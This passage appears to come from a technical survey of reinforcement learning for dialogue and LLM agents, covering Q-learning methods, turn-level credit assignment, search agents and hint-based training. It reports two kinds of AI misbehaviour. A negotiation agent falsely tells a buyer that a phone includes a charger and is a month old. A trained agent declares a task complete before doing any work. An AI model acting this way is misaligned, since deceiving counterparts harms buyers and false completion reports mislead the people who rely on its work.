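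The Q-network learned from recorded conversations between people, so the agent needed no practice with a simulator. Its training target was

r + γ · max Q(s′, aᵢ)

where the maximum runs only over a few replies aᵢ that the language model proposed for the next state. This limits the overestimation that had troubled Jaques and colleagues' word-level Q-learning.

Verma and colleagues tested the agents against five simulated buyers. They measured revenue by the average sale price as a share of the list price, counting failed negotiations as zero.

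| Seller | Deals | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Word-level REINFORCE, as in *Deal or No Deal?* | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| Dialogue-act agent, best version | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| CHAI, best version | 88.7% | 0.67 |

Adding Q-values tripled the language model's revenue without changing how it generates text. CHAI made significantly more deals than the dialogue-act agent that He He and colleagues built in 2018, but earned about the same revenue. Its advantage over that agent is that nobody had to design the dialogue acts.

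Sixteen people also negotiated with three of the agents. They gave CHAI 15.8 points out of 20 for qualities such as coherence, the language model 12.8, and a dialogue-act agent 11.3. The dialogue-act agent was a weak version, though, and averaged a revenue of only 0.42 in simulation. CHAI was also not rewarded for honesty. In one printed conversation, it tells a buyer that the phone comes with a charger and is only a month old, although the advertisement mentions neither.

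In related work, *QLASS* (2025) argues that online Q-learning is often impractical for language because the possible actions are unbounded and rewards are rare. It instead trains a Q-network on values computed in advance from trees of attempted solutions, then uses the network to guide an agent's search.

### Adding values to the word probabilities

Ranking whole replies can only help if one of the proposals is good. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, applied the values to each word instead. Their method, ILQL, keeps one language model that imitates the recorded conversations and trains a second one to predict values. When the system writes, it chooses each word with a probability proportional to

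p(a | s) · exp(β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

where p is the imitating model, V(s) is the value of the state, and β sets how strongly the values count. With β = 1, the three words in the example get probabilities of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.003. With β = 5, "want" rises to 0.64 and "purple" almost disappears. The imitating model keeps the English fluent, and the Q-values only have to settle the choice between sensible words.

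ILQL also avoids taking a maximum over words that nobody used. It trains its Q-values towards the target r + γ · V(s′) and trains V on the recorded words by minimising a lopsided squared error. This error has weight τ when V is below a recorded word's Q-value and 1 − τ when V is above it. Suppose two recorded words are equally common and have Q-values of 0 and 10. With τ = 0.5, the best V is their average, 5. With τ = 0.9, it is 9, close to the maximum.

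Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the agent asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point per turn until a program can identify the picture from the answers. One variant of the reward also subtracted two points whenever the answerer said yes or no, and a stricter variant extended this penalty to any similarly uninformative answer. The table gives average returns with a simulated answerer.

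| Training | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitation of the best conversations | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Values of the recorded behaviour only | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

On the original reward, ILQL gained almost nothing over imitation, because the people in the recordings already asked good questions. With the penalties, ILQL had to find a strategy that those people seldom used, and it did much better than imitation. Most of that gain came from using value estimates at all. The third method predicts after each word how well the conversation will turn out, but doesn't use the Bellman equation to improve that estimate, and it was only slightly behind ILQL under the first penalty.

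When carefully tuned, CHAI did about as well as ILQL in this game, but it took more than twice as long to produce replies. ILQL is still in use, and *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as one of two popular ways to learn from recorded interactions.

### Making the probabilities into Q-values

ILQL addresses only part of the 2016 objection, because the layers that predict its values start from random weights. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) blame this random initialization for Q-learning often doing worse than imitation on language tasks in earlier evaluations.

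One method trains the word probabilities themselves to represent values. If all returns lie between 0 and 1, a word that people used 40% of the time and that leads to an expected return of 0.5 should end up with a probability of about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Training uses the ordinary likelihood objective and adds no new layers, but it weights each recorded word by its estimated value and spreads the remaining weight over the other words. The resulting probabilities then adjust an ordinary imitation model, much as ILQL's values do.

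Hong and colleagues' tests included twenty questions, with 158 possible objects and a point lost for each question. Imitation scored −17.3, ILQL −14.2 and Q-SFT −13.1. When they used a tenth of the data and larger versions of GPT-2, Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew, which is consistent with Q-SFT making better use of pretraining. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

There is also a more direct answer to the problem of scale. *B-Coder* (2023), on writing programs, started its Q-function from a pretrained model's scaled outputs. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, used the model's outputs as Q-values throughout. They count the usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model p as part of the reward. The best Q-values then satisfy

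Q(s, a) = r(s, a)/β + log p(a | s) + V(s′)

V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

where β is now the strength of the penalty and V is zero once the reply is complete. If the task reward r is zero everywhere, the solution is Q = log p. The pretrained log-probabilities are then exactly the right Q-values, and training only has to learn what the reward adds. In the three-word example with β = 1, treating the old Q-values as final rewards, the new ones are 14.5, 14.3 and 9.4. "Purple" is now five points behind instead of one.

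The training program squares one error for the whole reply y to a prompt x:

[log π(y | x) − log p(y | x) + V(x) − r(x, y)/β]²

On six mathematics benchmarks, this method scored an average of 1.3 points higher than GRPO. It also outperformed PPO and took 22.5% less time to train than PPO. PPO and GRPO are the two standard policy-gradient methods for language models. PPO limits the size of each update and usually learns a value estimate, while GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also ties Q-values to log-probabilities, but reports that the direct version tends to diverge because the target moves with the policy.

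So the 2016 argument holds for a network that simply replaces word probabilities with raw returns, but not for Q-learning in general. Whether Yuan and colleagues' version would work in conversation is less clear. When a model writes an answer, the next state is just the text plus the new word. A user's reply is random. An unbiased gradient for the squared Bellman error then requires two independent next states from the same point, as *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) explains, and a real user answers each message only once. (A DQN avoids this by holding its target fixed during each update.)

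### One reply as the whole episode

InstructGPT-style preference training avoided the problem of assigning credit across turns by treating each reply as a complete episode. The state was the conversation so far, the model wrote one reply, a reward model scored it, and the episode ended. Credit therefore had to be divided only among the words of that reply. Developers did not need a user simulator, because labellers could compare two replies to the same recorded conversation.

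This training gives a reply no credit for what it makes possible later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants help with an article. A model trained this way may write an introduction straight away, which looks helpful, when it would have been better to ask about the tone.

Single-reply training doesn't rule out such questions. If labellers scored each reply by how well the conversation would eventually go, their scores would be Q-values, and choosing the best-scoring reply would be the right long-term policy. But they would have to guess the user's answer and everything after it. Wu and colleagues replaced the guess with a simulation. Their reward for a reply m after the conversation h is

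MR(m | h) = average of R over simulated continuations

where R combines success at the task, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. GPT-4o-mini plays the user for up to a set number of further turns. The rest of the training is the same as for single replies.

They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks and compared it with a version whose prompt encouraged it to ask questions. The best trained version raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5%, the share of tests its code passed from 11.0% to 14.0%, and the BLEU similarity of its documents to the originals from 35.0 to 38.5. The gain in mathematics is about eight problems out of 200 and could be chance, but all three tasks improved. Looking further ahead generally helped. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

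The model was trained only with simulated users, so a study with 201 crowdworkers is better evidence. People who wrote documents with the model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than people who used models trained without the long-term reward.

### Crediting a conversation or a turn

CollabLLM simulates several futures for every reply, which is expensive. A cheaper option is to run whole conversations and compare their results, as GRPO does. For one task, the program samples K conversations with final rewards R₁ to R_K, and gives every word the agent wrote in conversation k the same advantage:

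Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

A turn-level method judges each message a by its own consequences:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return after sending the message, and V is the average over the messages the policy might have sent.

Suppose a user asks a system to book "the Carrey film" when two actors named Carrey have films showing. Half the time the system asks which one the user means, and otherwise it guesses. Asking leads to the right booking 80% of the time and guessing 50%, so the average success rate is V = 0.65. In one conversation, the system asks, gets a clear answer, and then books the wrong day.

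| Message | Conversation-level advantage | Turn-level advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which Carrey | −1 | 0.80 − 0.65 = +0.15 |
| Books the wrong day | −1 | 0 − 0.80 = −0.80 |

(The middle column assumes that two of the four sampled conversations succeeded.) Conversation-level credit makes the question less likely, although it was the right thing to say. This error averages out over many conversations, because those with a question succeed more often. Turn-level credit reaches the same result with less noise if the estimates of Q and V are good.

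*ArCHer* (2024), an early method for language models, trained at two levels, whole messages and the words within them. A critic, a network that estimates values, scored each message, and a policy gradient used that score to train the model's choice of words. The critic therefore handled only one step per turn.

Yifei Zhou, who led that project, later used a different critic in *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The team trained agents to write a program with a simulated colleague who knows the details. The agent gets a vague description, has up to ten rounds to ask questions, and is rewarded only if the final code passes ten hidden tests.

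During training, their critic also receives the reference solution, so it can recognise a question about a detail that matters, even though the agent could not have known the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that outputting a value through a new layer generalised poorly, so they define the advantage of a message as the average log-probability that the critic gives to its words. The critic learns from pairs of conversations to give the better one a higher total advantage. The objection to a new layer is the same as the one raised in 2016, and *Q-SFT* uses much the same remedy.

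The method succeeded about six percentage points more often than other multi-turn training methods. However, the simulated colleague could always consult the finished code. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real person might have only a general idea of the result, in which case asking questions would help less reliably.

*One Model, All Roles*, the study of self-play for social skills, also uses a two-level method. In that study, treating a long conversation as a single sequence gave very noisy advantages. The training program first passes the final reward back from turn to turn, then treats each turn's advantage as a reward for the words in that turn.

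### Using the customer's next message

A critic is an additional network to train, and its mistakes become the agent's. Zhao and colleagues, whose Qwen3 agents practised with simulated customers, took turn-level credit from the customer's next message instead. It counts as +1 if the customer confirms something, supplies information the agent asked for or ends the conversation, −1 if the customer objects, asks for clarification or changes their mind, and 0 if the message is vague. The program standardises these scores across conversations at the same turn and adds them to the conversation-level advantage:

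A = A_conversation + λ · A_reaction

In the Carrey example, suppose two of the four conversations contain a question and two contain a guess, and the only bad reaction is to a wrong guess. The reaction advantage is −1.73 for the wrong guess and 0.58 for the other three messages. With λ = 0.5, the question in the failed conversation gets −1 + 0.29 = −0.71, while the wrong guess gets −1.87. The question is still penalized, but much less than the guess.

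The extra credit raised the average success rate across nine domains of the τ-bench family from 34.7% to 40.6% for the eight-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from the two telecom domains, where its success rates rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. On the other seven domains, its average rose by only 0.4 points, while the smaller model's rose by 2.7.

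The telecom gains are still notable because reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks. When Zhao and colleagues randomised the reaction scores for the smaller model, the telecom gain disappeared, so the content of the reactions seems to matter. But the scores came from private labels that the simulator attached to its messages. Real customers don't supply such labels, so a deployed system would have to infer them from the customer's words.

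### Search agents

Search agents now do part of what KB-InfoBot did, without its list of slots. In *Search-R1* (2025), Jin, Zeng and colleagues trained language models to write search queries while reasoning, read the results, and search again if needed. The reward depends on the final answer. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the same skill without calling a real search engine.

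KB-InfoBot needed its soft lookup partly so that training could backpropagate errors through the database. A search agent doesn't need this because its query is a sequence of sampled words, and a policy gradient can make the whole query more or less likely according to the result. Training excludes the retrieved text from the update because the model didn't write it. The agent can write any query, but unlike KB-InfoBot, it has no probability for each row, so it has to judge how uncertain the match is from the retrieved text.

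*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) included a similar task, in which an agent queries a database in SQL over up to ten turns. The researchers trained the agent with GRPO and measured how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded. After training, this rate rose from 33.5% to 46.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 40.8% to 49.4% for Qwen3-8B. With only a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-4B gained nothing, and Qwen3-8B fell from 29.8% to 27.0%.

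Value learning can help with search too. On WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent must find a product matching a description, *Q-SFT* scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for imitation and 0.57 for a version of ArCHer trained on recorded data.

### Better recovery, not better steps

The lack of improvement with few turns also occurred on tasks other than databases. The next table gives Qwen3-4B's success rates on all four of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, again counting the best of eight attempts. FrozenLake is a grid puzzle, DeepCoder-MT is programming with test results after each attempt, and BFCL is tool use. In the "mixed limits" variant of the training, the turn limit differs from task to task and the prompt states it.

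| Task | Turns allowed | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with mixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| | all | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| | all | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL | quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| | all | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| SQL | quarter | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| | all | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

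To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained models in identical situations and compared their next actions. For FrozenLake, they computed the exact Q-value of every action, and for DeepCoder-MT, they ran the tests on each attempt. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT, but after a deliberately inserted mistake, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. From those points, the trained model solved 51.3% of the puzzles, compared with 38.6% for the untrained one, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9%.

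This is to be expected when the reward arrives only at the end. A conversation that goes wrong and then recovers gets the same reward as one that was right from the start, so training does little to discourage the mistake. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the final reward rose by 0.33 while the quality of individual steps fell by 0.10. The exact Q-values may slightly underrate the trained model, because they assume perfect play afterwards, and a model that is good at recovering can take more risks. Still, an agent that issues refunds or deletes records can't always undo a mistake.

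Mixed turn limits reduced the problem, because with few turns there is no time to recover. Turn-level rewards helped when they were accurate. On FrozenLake, using exact Q-values as rewards improved results with few turns. On BFCL, where exact values were not available, two methods with finer credit assignment did little better than GRPO when turns were short.

### When every attempt fails

Comparing conversations also requires at least one success. If every attempt at a task fails, the rewards are the same, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the update. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time and makes eight attempts per update will fail all eight in about 85% of updates (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). The film-ticket learners had the same difficulty, and needed a rule-based agent's conversations to get started.

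*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a hint instead. If too few of the agent's attempts at a task succeed, a second language model reads them together with a reference solution and writes a short instruction. The agent then tries again with the instruction in its prompt and learns from the new attempts by ordinary GRPO. These attempts suit a policy-gradient method better than another agent's conversations would, because the agent produced them itself.

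The agent might learn to depend on the hint. Su and colleagues examined successful attempts at tasks that the original model could not solve, and in 78% of them the hint strongly influenced only one turn. The agent would have handled most of the other turns in much the same way without it, and the reward strengthened those turns too. Across three models and two sets of tasks (operating simulated apps and repairing software), average scores without hints were 7% to 58% higher in relative terms than with plain GRPO.

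A more direct use of the same information failed. Su and colleagues trained the agent to match, at each word, the probabilities it would have produced with the hint, and it learned to act confidently without the knowledge that the hint had supplied. In one case it declared a task complete before computing anything. Its performance could also fall below that of the untrained model. Hints also require a reference solution, which exists for a software repair but not for most conversations.
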